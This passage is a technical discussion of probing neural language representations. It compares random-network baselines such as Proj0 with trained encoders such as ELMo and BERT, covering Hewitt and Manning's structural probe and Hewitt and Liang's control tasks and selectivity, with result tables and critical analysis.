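The reservoir does not have to be a neural network. Lukoševičius and Jaeger describe an experiment in which researchers fed the input into a container of water through mechanical actuators, filmed the surface, and trained a multilayer perceptron on the recordings. The perceptron learned several classification tasks. The ripples kept the information available, but all of the learning took place in the perceptron. Similarly, a probe on an untrained LSTM does all of the learning, using information that the LSTM keeps available.

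As with the longer sentence vectors above, a larger reservoir generally helps the read-out. Wieting and Kiela relate this to Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a complex classification problem is more likely to become linearly separable when mapped nonlinearly into a higher-dimensional space. Pilault, Park and Pal (2020), in *On the impressive performance of randomly weighted encoders in summarization tasks*, found a similar effect in a system that summarises news articles. They fixed the recurrent encoder at random weights and trained the word vectors and the decoder that writes the summary. Increasing the encoder's hidden size from 64 to 1,024 reduced its disadvantage in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from about 7 points to about 3.

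Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, tested how much grammar a read-out can learn from a random recurrent network when it is trained on far more data than any probe. They trained the output layer of an echo state network to predict the next word in about 100 million words of text. They then tested the network on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs. A model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability, and chance accuracy is 50%.

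| Model | BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Echo state network, 1,024 units | 56.2 |
| Echo state network, 65,536 units | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 architecture, trained on the same text | 58.7 |
| LSTM, trained on the same text | 67.8 |
| GPT-2 as released by OpenAI | 82.2 |

The largest echo state network slightly outperforms a transformer trained on the same text, but all the models made only one pass through that text, which is very little training for a transformer. The trained LSTM is the better comparison because it is also recurrent, and it outperforms the echo state network by 7 points. A read-out can thus learn some grammar from a random recurrence, but training the recurrence adds considerably more.

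The form of the read-out also matters. Köster and Uchida (2025), in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, predicted the next character in Shakespeare with three models of about 155,000 trainable parameters each. A random reservoir with a linear read-out had a test loss of 2.01, and a small transformer had 1.67. A read-out that used a small neural network to adjust its weights to the reservoir's state lowered the loss to 1.73, even with a much smaller reservoir. Zhang and Bowman used only an MLP probe, and a linear probe might have lowered the untrained network's score even when trained on all the labels.

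### Can the probe recover the neighbouring words?

To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single state. For the sentence "I love NLP" and an offset of −2, the probe receives the state at "NLP" and should predict "I". The possible outputs were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the treebank text.

The untrained LSTM was better at identifying nearby words than every trained one. If tagging depended only on that ability, it should also have scored highest on tagging, but the bidirectional language models and translation encoders scored higher. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders capture syntactic features beyond word identity.

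This conclusion seems right, but it doesn't establish what the features are. A state might record that the previous word was a determiner without recording whether it was "the" or "a". A probe trained on such states would do badly on the word-identity test and well on tagging, particularly with few labels. The states would contain grammatical information that the network learned in training, but only about the categories of nearby words, not about a syntactic tree.

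The evidence for memorisation is indirect. The test shows that a probe can recover the neighbouring words from the random states, but not that the tagging probe uses them. It also leaves out the most frequent function words, such as "the" and "of", which are among the best clues to a neighbour's tag. These should be easier to recover, though, because a probe has more examples of them. A more direct check would be to score the tagging probe separately on word combinations that did and did not occur in its training data.

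The untrained network also shows that at least part of the difference between layers comes from the architecture. Earlier work on translation models found that the first LSTM layer predicts parts of speech better than the second, which could suggest that training puts simpler information lower down. Zhang and Bowman found the same order without training, at 93.7 for the first layer and 90.5 for the second. In the word-identity test, the first layer was better for adjacent words and the second tended to be better for more distant ones, a pattern especially clear in the untrained network. Stacking LSTM layers spreads information over a wider stretch of the sentence whatever the weights are.

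### Trained encoders that score below the random one

With the full probe data, all the autoencoders and the skip-thought encoders trained on 1 million sentences scored lower than the untrained network on both tasks. Skip-thought encoders trained on 63 million sentences scored well above it, reaching 95.6 on parts of speech and 90.3 on supertags.

It would be a mistake to infer that the random network contains more syntax than the autoencoders. The comparison on supertags reverses as the labels run out. These are the first-layer scores of an autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences:

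| Probe data | Untrained LSTM | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.3–85.4 | 83.2 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| 1% | 60.9–62.0 | 66.8 |

This autoencoder's decoder has attention, so it can use the state of each input word while generating the output. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, which it could do if each state mainly identified its own word. Training would then have done little to preserve information about neighbouring words, which a probe trained on many labelled words can use in a random network. The low score with the full training data still shows that learning to copy sentences adds little that helps such a probe tag words.

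The forward-only language models also scored below the untrained network on supertags, with 84.9 at best, but for a different reason. The untrained network is bidirectional, while the forward models' states contain nothing about the words to the right, and the supertag of "running" depends on whether an object follows. On parts of speech, where the following words matter less, the forward models beat the untrained network, reaching 95.4. A fairer control for them would be a random network that also reads only forward.

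Zhang and Bowman's ranking of the training tasks is less sensitive to the amount of probe data. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored higher on both tagging tasks than translation encoders trained on 5 million, and it kept that lead with 10% and 1% of the labels. Zhang and Bowman caution that part of the language model's advantage may come from the similarity between language modeling and tagging, which both require a prediction at every word, rather than from learning more syntax.

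### Probe training size as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings about a trained network with the same analysis of a randomised copy. For a probe, the result of this comparison also depends on the amount of labelled training data. On part-of-speech tagging, Zhang and Bowman's language model is more accurate than the untrained network by 3.2, 5.6 or 20.3 points, depending on how much of the treebank is used to train the probe. All three figures are correct, so a curve of accuracy against the amount of probe data is more informative than any one of them.

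The representations can also be compared by how many labels each needs to reach a given score. With 1% of the labels, the language model scores 94.8 on parts of speech, higher than the untrained network scores with all of them. Training the network therefore raises the part-of-speech score more than a hundredfold increase in labels does. On supertags, the language model needs between 1% and 10% of the labels to match the untrained network's best score.

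Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, argue for this horizontal reading. They define a representation's sample complexity as the smallest number of examples n at which the probe's expected loss is at most a tolerance ε. For part-of-speech tagging with ε = 0.1, ELMo's first LSTM layer needed 237,967 examples and its second needed the whole set of 474,838. The static layer did not reach the target. Online codelength, which corresponds to the area under the curve of loss against data, still depends on the size of the dataset. It ranked the static layer best with 461 examples and the first LSTM layer best with the whole set.

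They also give an artificial example of why such curves cross. The label is the parity of certain bits in a string (whether an odd or even number of them are 1). One representation is the correct label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. A probe on the noisy label does well immediately but can never eliminate the errors, while a probe on the raw string starts near chance and becomes perfect once it has enough examples to learn which bits count. An untrained network is like the raw string because it preserves much of the input but leaves the probe to learn the rule.

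Some newer probing research reports the whole curve of probe error against training data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with 32 to 1,000,000 labels. For probes that judge whether a statement is true, they found that error falls from chance towards a floor, and that D labels produce a fraction D/(D + D₀) of the total drop. D₀, the number of labels needed for half the drop, was 8,200 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, the small model's probe has achieved about 11% of its total drop and the large model's about 81%. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0, the two fitted errors differ by about 0.32 at 1,000 labels, but only 0.12 at a million.

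## The structural probe and its four baselines

A probe can often tag a word correctly from the word and its immediate neighbours, but a dependency tree also links words that are far apart. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" is only one edge from "chef", which comes six words earlier, but four edges from "store", which comes right before it. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test whether distances between a model's vectors match distances in the tree. They ran it on ELMo, BERT and four baselines, the strongest of which is Proj0, the random LSTM over ELMo's static embeddings.

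### Tree distance as distance between vectors

The tree distance between two words, d_T(i, j), is the number of edges on the path between them. The probe predicts it from the words' vectors hᵢ and hⱼ with the formula

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To compute the distance between two words, the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by a matrix B, squares each entry and adds up the squares. The probe learns only B, which is the same for every pair of words in every sentence. The vectors also encode meaning and other information, so the raw distance between them may not match the distance between the words in the syntax tree. B can shrink the directions unrelated to syntax and stretch the ones that encode it.

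To find B, Hewitt and Manning minimised the loss

L(B) = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

over the parsed training sentences s of the Penn Treebank, where |s| is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum adds up the errors for all pairs of words. Dividing by |s|², the number of pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating the total.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked much better than ordinary ones, but they did not settle why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. In the sentence "the old dog barked", for example, "barked" is the root, "dog" depends on "barked", and "the" and "old" both depend on "dog". So "dog" is one edge from each of the other words, and those three are two edges from one another.

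No arrangement of points has these numbers as its ordinary distances. If "the" and "old" are 2 apart and "dog" is 1 from each, "dog" must lie halfway between them. By the same reasoning, "dog" lies halfway between "the" and "barked". But then "old" and "barked" are the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

Squared distances avoid the problem. Coenen and colleagues put the root at the origin and place every other word one unit from its head, each time in a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

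- barked: (0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- the: (1, 1, 0)
- old: (1, 0, 1)

"The" and "old" now differ by (0, 1, −1), which has the required squared length of 2. The squared distances between the other pairs are also correct. The same construction works for any tree and needs n − 1 dimensions for n words.

### From distances to a tree

The probe outputs a table of distances, so Hewitt and Manning compute its minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm can find this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the remaining word closest to any word already in the tree. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues note, this requires only the order of the distances. The predicted distances can therefore be numerically wrong and still give the right tree.

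UUAS scores the edges of that tree. Hewitt and Manning also report a distance correlation, which compares the predicted and true rankings of each word's distances to the other words. They average this correlation first over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50.

Distances are symmetric, so they cannot show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore train a second probe on depth, the number of edges between a word and the root. It predicts the depth of word i as ‖Bhᵢ‖², using its own matrix B and a loss of the same form. The squared lengths of the coordinates above are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which match the depths of the four words. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, and *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) later used this to combine the two probes and produce directed trees.

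In the ideal construction, a single set of coordinates gives both distance and depth. When Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) tried to get both from one matrix in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, the UUAS of ELMo's first LSTM layer fell from 77.0 to 69.8, while its accuracy at finding the root fell only from 86.5% to 85.6%. ELMo's vectors evidently fit the ideal geometry only loosely.

### Why the probe is weaker than a parser

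*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe's prediction for two words depends only on the difference between their vectors. Any influence of the words in between must already be in those vectors. A neural parser, unlike the probe, can run a further network over the whole sentence before deciding which words to link.

The probe also has a harder target than a parser. The parse tree of a 20-word sentence has 19 edges, but the probe's loss counts the error on all 190 pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning call this an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge and accept that a deep network would parse more accurately.

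Chen and colleagues removed the restriction to a linear map. They instead ran a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, over the sentence and trained it to produce vectors at the right distances. With probes trained on distance and depth together, the UUAS rose from 20.1 to 68.4 for ELMo's static embeddings and from 69.8 to 87.8 for the first LSTM layer, so the gap between the two shrank from about 50 points to 19. The static embeddings contained no more syntax than before; their score rose because the GRU had learned from the treebank how to combine them.

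The restriction may also make the probe miss edges that the vectors could support. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance D with 2 − 2exp(−D/2σ²), where σ is a constant. This adds no parameters to B, and it raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English. They infer that BERT encodes some of its syntax non-linearly.

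That inference is doubtful. The new distance always increases with D, so for any given B the two probes rank the word pairs in the same order and produce the same spanning tree. The better trees must therefore come from a better B, which the linear probe could have used just as well. White and colleagues themselves suggest that training would find one because the new distance levels off for words that are far apart, which shifts the emphasis to nearby words, where the edges are. The parser of Hall Maudslay and colleagues supports this explanation, since it gained 11.1 points in English when only the loss changed. Much of the structural probe's shortfall in UUAS seems to come from fitting all the distances.

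### What each baseline isolates

Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines with features that would help a parser but without the ability to parse.

**Linear** is the linear-chain baseline. It uses no vectors, so it isolates word order, and it reaches a UUAS of 48.9 because many common relations are short. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured edge lengths in the Penn Treebank by relation. At least 90% of edges span no more than two words for adjectives, auxiliary verbs and noun compounds, seven words for subjects, and 17 words for adverbial clauses. By their counts, relations with the two-word limit make up about 28% of the test edges.

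**ELMo0** is ELMo's layer of static embeddings, which isolates word identity. The probe cannot build a sensible tree from it, because two occurrences of a word have the same vector. In "the dog chased the cat", the predicted distance between the two instances of "the" is zero whatever B is, so the spanning tree will link them, although they are four edges apart in the true tree. The vectors also don't indicate which "the" belongs to "dog".

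**Decay0** gives each word a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence, with weight 1/2ᵈ for a word d places away. This fixed rule adds information about nearby words without using a network. The weights don't depend on direction, so "man" has the same vector in "man bites dog" as in "dog bites man".

**Proj0** replaces the fixed rule with a random bidirectional LSTM with 1,024 outputs, as in ELMo. Its two halves process earlier and later words separately, so the probe can tell left from right. Comparing Proj0 with Decay0 shows what a recurrent architecture adds before any training.

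### A worked example with Decay0

"The old dog barked" is short enough to show how a probe can get a tree out of such averages. Suppose the four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that each word has a coordinate of its own. Using the Decay0 weights without dividing by their sum, the vectors are:

- the: (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8)
- old: (1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/4)
- dog: (1/4, 1/2, 1, 1/2)
- barked: (1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1)

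If B leaves the vectors unchanged, the squared distance between "the" and "old" is (1/2)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/8)² = 0.58. The table gives the squared distance for every pair, before and after a change to B described below.

| Pair | Tree distance | B changes nothing | B reweights two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| the – old | 2 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| old – dog | 1 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
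| the – dog | 1 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| old – barked | 2 | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| the – barked | 2 | 1.66 | 1.80 |

In the first column of predictions, the three smallest distances are between neighbours, so the spanning tree is a chain linking each word to the next. It recovers old – dog and dog – barked but has the – old instead of the – dog, so the UUAS is two out of three. Averaging over nearby words makes neighbours similar, so an untrained probe produces a tree that follows the word order.

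Now let B double the coordinate for "old" and halve the one for "dog". "The" and "dog" are both next to "old", so each contains half of its vector. The "old" coordinate therefore cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, and doubling it moves "old" away from both without changing the distance between them. Halving the "dog" coordinate brings "the" and "dog" closer together and leaves "old" nearer to "dog" than to "the". The shortest links that connect all the words are now dog – barked, the – dog and old – dog, which form the true tree.

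The matrix B can generalize from "old" and "dog" to new text if the static embeddings of adjectives share some directions and those of nouns share others. B can then reweight whole classes of words, and it acts as a rule of thumb that links the words on either side of an adjective and attaches the adjective to the noun.

The same weights correctly leave "the dog barked" as a chain. In "the big old dog", they recover the edges the–dog and old–dog but wrongly attach "big" to "the". They therefore get two of the three edges right, while the chain gets one. A linear probe can therefore learn to depart from the chain even when the representation is only a mechanical mixture of nearby words. It learns the rule from the treebank and uses the representation to identify the words the rule applies to.

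### How the baselines compare with ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning probed a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words and both sizes of BERT. These are their scores on the Penn Treebank test set:

| Representation | UUAS | Root accuracy | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.9 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
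| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

ELMo0 is far below the chain but well above chance. A random tree over 20 words contains 10% of the true edges on average, since it has 19 of the 190 possible edges. Word identity helps because some kinds of words are much more likely to be linked than others.

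This floor helps check other results. Vigneaux and colleagues got a UUAS of only 9.3 from a version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences, and concluded that the model does not encode dependency trees at any depth. But guessing would give about 9.3, and the model's vectors should at least identify the words, as ELMo0's do. The score also conflicts with the earlier finding, discussed by Kulmizev and Nivre, that a probe could decode trees from models trained on scrambled text. A processing fault could explain this, so the figure needs checking before anyone treats it as the score of a model without syntax.

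Decay0 beats the chain by only 2.8 points. Rules like the one in the worked example evidently help little on real newspaper sentences when the representation is a symmetric average.

Proj0 does considerably better, covering 10.9 of the 28.1 points (39%) by which ELMo1 beats the chain. Hewitt and Manning inspected the trees from Proj0 and found mostly simple departures from the chain. This is consistent with the probe learning local rules for modifying the chain, but they did not measure how common such departures were.

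*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) makes this kind of measurement, comparing the trees that a structural probe recovers from speech models with both the true parses and the chain. The recovered trees end up closer to the true parses for models trained on speech, but closer to the chain for a model trained on other sounds. The same comparison for Proj0 would show how much of its 59.8 comes from neighbouring words alone.

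Proj0's share of ELMo1's lead over the chain also depends on the metric. The distance correlation is 0.58 for the chain, 0.73 for Proj0 and 0.83 for ELMo1, so Proj0 covers 60% of the gap. Random recurrence seems to capture the rough layout of the tree better than its exact edges. The correlation can improve when a word three edges away is merely ranked as farther than a word one edge away, but UUAS counts only edges that are exactly right.

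Hewitt and Manning conclude that transformations encoding syntax trees exist for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. The scores, however, support only a difference of degree. Every baseline scores far below ELMo1, but Proj0 still recovers three in five edges, and the method sets no threshold score for encoding trees.

The comparison is also less informative for BERT than for ELMo. BERT-large scores 22.7 points above Proj0, but it differs from Proj0 in architecture, size and word vectors as well as training. A fair control for BERT would be a transformer with random weights.

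### Why words alone predict the root better than the edges

The baselines rank differently on the depth task. ELMo0 has the lowest UUAS in the table, yet it identifies the root in 54.3% of sentences. The chain, which treats the first word as the root, identifies it correctly in 2.9%.

Depth is a property of a single word, and many words have a typical depth. A determiner depends on a noun, which usually depends on something else, so "the" is almost never near the top of the tree. A past-tense verb such as "barked" is often the root. With static embeddings, the depth probe assigns each word type a fixed number, ‖Bh‖², and picks the word with the lowest number in the sentence as the root. This is usually correct if the sentence has only one verb.

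An edge connects two particular word occurrences. Static embeddings can indicate that determiners attach to nouns, but not which noun a given determiner attaches to in a sentence with three. The same weakness limits root accuracy in longer sentences. In the chef example, "ran" and "was" are both verbs, and only the context shows that "ran" belongs to a relative clause.

Decay0 and ELMo0 have identical scores on both depth metrics, whereas Proj0 raises root accuracy to 64.4%. One possible reason is that Proj0 is sensitive to the direction of context words and Decay0 is not. A verb shortly after "who" is probably in a relative clause, but a verb shortly before "who" may well be the main verb. Decay0 gives "who" the same weight in both cases if the distance is the same. Hewitt and Manning did not test this explanation, but a version of Decay0 with separate averages for the left and right context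 would test it.

ELMo1 reaches 86.5%, another 22.1 points above Proj0, so training the recurrence helps with finding the root as well as edges. But an accuracy of 60% on this task would not be evidence of learned structure, even though it is many times the chain's score.

### How many dimensions the probe needs

The scores in the table come from probes with square matrices. For ELMo, B is 1,024 by 1,024, which gives the probe just over a million parameters, about as many as the MLP that Zhang and Bowman used for tagging. Although the probe is linear, at this size it has a lot of capacity to fit its training data.

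Hewitt and Manning therefore tried matrices with fewer rows. With k rows, B maps each vector to k numbers and has rank at most k. UUAS stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, for ELMo and for both sizes of BERT. At k = 64, the probe for ELMo has 65,536 parameters, one sixteenth as many as the full matrix. The trained models' high scores thus do not depend on a very large probe.

Other studies have found similar results. Chen and colleagues found no gain beyond about 64 dimensions on BERT-base. Vigneaux and colleagues, who used only k = 64, got a UUAS of 81.5 from BERT-base. This is slightly above the 79.8 in the table, but they measured it on the development sentences and at a point between layers 7 and 8. Their four other models, including the much larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters), scored between 76.2 and 78.8.

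The plateau in the rank experiment may come from the geometry of trees rather than from a small subspace that the models reserve for syntax. A construction by Coenen and colleagues represents the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words exactly in 64 dimensions, so a probe that fits one tree at a time would gain little from more. The rank experiment also covered only trained models. If Proj0 levelled off at the same rank, the plateau would reflect the task more than anything the models had learned.

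### What Proj0 leaves untested

Proj0 randomises the recurrence but keeps ELMo's trained word vectors, ELMo0. Peters and colleagues trained the layer that produces these vectors jointly with the LSTMs, so the vectors contain whatever information about individual words helped to predict neighbouring words, very likely including their parts of speech.

In the worked example, B could depart from the chain for adjectives in general only if their embeddings shared a direction, and that shared direction would come from training. Some of Proj0's 59.8 points must therefore come from training too.

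Running the same random LSTM over random word vectors would show how many, but Hewitt and Manning do not report that baseline. Zhang and Bowman's tagging results suggest that the number might be small when the probe trains on the whole treebank, since random static vectors did almost as well as trained ones in that setting. But their probe was an MLP, which may be better than a linear map at learning the properties of arbitrary vectors.

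Proj0 may also be weaker than a random recurrent network could be. Hewitt and Manning report a single score for it, with no range over different random weights and no sign that they tuned the scale of those weights. Wieting and Kiela found that a poor choice of scale lowered a random LSTM's score by 12 points on practical tasks. It is also unclear whether Proj0 matches ELMo's internal size. ELMo's LSTMs have 4,096 memory cells in each direction and compress their output to 512 numbers. If Proj0 is an ordinary LSTM with 512 cells in each direction, as its description suggests, it has one-eighth as many memory cells. A better random network would narrow the gap to ELMo1, but by an unknown amount.

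Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raise an objection that would apply even to a perfectly matched random network. Beating that baseline shows that training made the vectors more useful, but the gain could come from a better record of the neighbouring words. They ran Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test on ELMo and BERT. With ELMo's first LSTM layer, the probe correctly predicted the previous or next word about 44% of the time, against 11% or 12% with the static layer. With BERT's best layers, it reached 51% for the previous word and 62% for the next. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that BERT may score higher on syntax probes because its vectors record the context more exactly.

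There are two reasons to doubt that this explains ELMo1's lead over Proj0. First, Zhang and Bowman found that an untrained LSTM preserves the identity of nearby words better than trained ones do, yet does worse at tagging. Second, the accuracy of identifying nearby words from ELMo's first LSTM layer falls quickly with distance, to 21% for words two places away and 13% for three, which would be little help in linking "chef" to "was".

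Neither point is decisive, because a vector can lose a word's identity and still record its part of speech, which may be enough to guess many edges. If ELMo1's advantage over Proj0 were mainly a better record of nearby words, it should come mostly from short edges, whereas learned hierarchy should also help with long ones. Hewitt and Manning do not report UUAS by edge length. Vigneaux and colleagues do for trained models, and find that accuracy drops steeply as edge length increases over the first few words, but they do not include a random network for comparison.

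## Control tasks: asking the probe to learn random labels

The score on Proj0 shows how well a probe can do without a trained recurrence, but not how the probe does it. The probe may identify each word from its vector and output the label that word usually had in the training data. To measure a probe's capacity for this, Hewitt and Liang train it again on the same vectors, with labels unrelated to grammar.

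### A random label for every word type

To build the control task for tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw one of the treebank's 45 tags at random for each word type and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. They draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data.

In the dependency task, the probe must pick out each word's head from the words of the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word or attach to the last word. These behaviours are possible in a sentence of any length, whereas a fixed random position, such as the 17th word, would not exist in a ten-word sentence.

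Here is one possible outcome for "the dog chased the cat":

| Word | Real tag | Random tag | Real head | Random behaviour | Random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | past-tense verb | dog | last word | cat |
| dog | noun | preposition | chased | itself | dog |
| chased | past-tense verb | noun | none (root) | first word | the |
| the | determiner | past-tense verb | cat | last word | cat |
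| cat | noun | adjective | chased | itself | cat |

The two instances of "the" have different heads in the real tree, but the same random head. Similarly, "run" would keep one random tag whether it was a noun or a verb. The random tags don't depend on context, and they follow no pattern across words, so knowing that "dog" is tagged "preposition" doesn't help the probe predict the tag for "cat". The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label separately. To predict the random heads, it must also recognise the first and last words of the sentence. This is probably easy, because most sentences end in a full stop and a recurrent network has read nothing before the first word.

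The real edge task is a little easier than parsing. Hewitt and Liang leave out the root and score each word's head separately, so the predicted heads need not form a tree.

### Selectivity and the ceiling on control accuracy

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo1, a linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly and learns 71.2% of the random tags, so its selectivity is 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scores 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity is 4.5. The MLP is much better at memorising random tags, but only 0.1 points more accurate on real ones.

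Even a perfect memory would not give a control accuracy of 100%, because the random label of a word that never occurs in the training data is unknowable. If s is the share of test words whose type occurs in training, and c is the chance of guessing the label of any other word, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)c

If 97% of the test words occurred in training and the probe guessed 10% of the rest correctly, the ceiling would be 97.3%. The MLP on Proj0 reached 95.5%, the highest control accuracy for tagging in the study, so the true ceiling is at least that high.

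### Which limits on the probe raise selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting the probe. The table shows selectivity on ELMo1, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The last column uses settings they chose by hand to make both accuracy and selectivity high.

| Task and probe | Default | With 40% dropout | Chosen using control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
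| Tags, linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
| Tags, MLP | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 | 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7 | 91.0 − 83.1 = 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 | 93.8 − 93.1 = 0.7 | 90.5 − 84.3 = 6.2 |

The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. It scores word j as the head of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix.

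For tagging, limiting the probe's size was most effective. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy by 12 points but its tagging accuracy by only 0.1, so tagging evidently required very little of the MLP's capacity. For edges, the best limit on the MLP was weight decay, which penalises large weights, though it lowered edge accuracy by 1.8 points. Both methods worked only within a narrow range of settings.

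Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. It reduced the selectivity of MLPs on tagging and hardly changed that of the one-layer MLP on edges, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity by 10 points. The study's running text gives the bilinear probe's selectivity with dropout, 16.7, as the probe's default result. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging but helped the MLPs on edges.

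Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that the probe needs fewer examples to learn tagging than to memorise random tags. But a smaller training set also limits how accurate the probe can be on the control task. A probe trained on 400 sentences has never seen many of the test words and can only guess their random tags, so selectivity would rise even if the probe memorised the tag of every word it did see. On edge prediction, cutting the training data considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

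Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the treebank tags as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects the plural ending and the proper noun separately, then combines them. If so, the MLP constructs some of its labels itself, and those labels are little evidence of how ELMo represents the word.

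### Selectivity on Proj0 and ELMo

The next table combines the two kinds of control. It gives accuracy on the real task, with selectivity in brackets, for probes with default settings.

| Representation | Tags, linear | Tags, MLP | Edges, bilinear | Edges, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) | 79.9 (−4.3) | 86.5 (−9.0) |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) | 89.7 (6.7) | 92.5 (−1.0) |
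| ELMo2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 89.5 (1.4) |

ELMo's upper layer (ELMo2) scores 0.3 points above Proj0 in tagging accuracy with the linear probe and 0.1 below with the MLP, so accuracy alone shows little benefit from training. But the linear probe learns 75.7% of the random tags on Proj0 and only 65.2% on ELMo2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on Proj0 depend heavily on word identity, while probes on ELMo2 must be using something that training added.

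This is a reasonable interpretation, but the scores don't prove it. A control accuracy of 65.2% means the probe can still memorise the labels of most of the words it is given, so it could be using word identity on ELMo2 as well. The control task also doesn't identify what training added, which could be a representation of the word's own part of speech or better information about the categories of its neighbours.

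The same argument applies to the two layers of ELMo. Several earlier studies found that ELMo1 is better than ELMo2 for tagging, and the linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo1. However, its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on ELMo2. ELMo1's small advantage in accuracy may arise because it is closer to the word embeddings, which makes words easier to identify. For edges, the bilinear probe is slightly more selective and 5.2 points more accurate on ELMo1, so ELMo1 does seem to be the better layer for syntactic links.

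Memorisation cannot easily explain why ELMo1 beats Proj0 on real edges. The bilinear probe has nearly the same control accuracy on both, at 83.0 and 84.2, and the MLP memorises slightly better on Proj0, at 95.5 against 93.5.

### How the strength of the probe changes the gap

ELMo1 leads Proj0 by 9.8 points with the bilinear probe and 6.0 with the MLP. The structural probe gave a lead of 17.2.

| Probe | Proj0 | ELMo1 | Gap | Share of Proj0's errors that ELMo1 avoids |
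|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 59.8 | 77.0 | 17.2 | 43% |
| Bilinear | 79.9 | 89.7 | 9.8 | 49% |
| MLP | 86.5 | 92.5 | 6.0 | 44% |

The structural probe's scores are not directly comparable with the other two. They are UUAS on the test sentences, whereas the other scores are for choosing each word's head on the development sentences, and the training objectives also differ. The fall from 9.8 to 6.0 is safer evidence because only the probe changes.

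Replacing the bilinear probe with the MLP adds 6.6 points on Proj0 and 2.8 on ELMo1. The MLP can separate the words mixed together in a random recurrent state better than a bilinear function can, and it can learn from the treebank which words go together. On ELMo1, training has already made much of this information easy to extract, so switching to the MLP helps less.

The last column of the table, however, shows that each probe makes 43% to 49% fewer errors on ELMo1 than on Proj0. Stronger probes narrow the gap in points, in large part because both scores approach 100. Neither scale is obviously right, so it is best to report both scores for several probes rather than a single gap.

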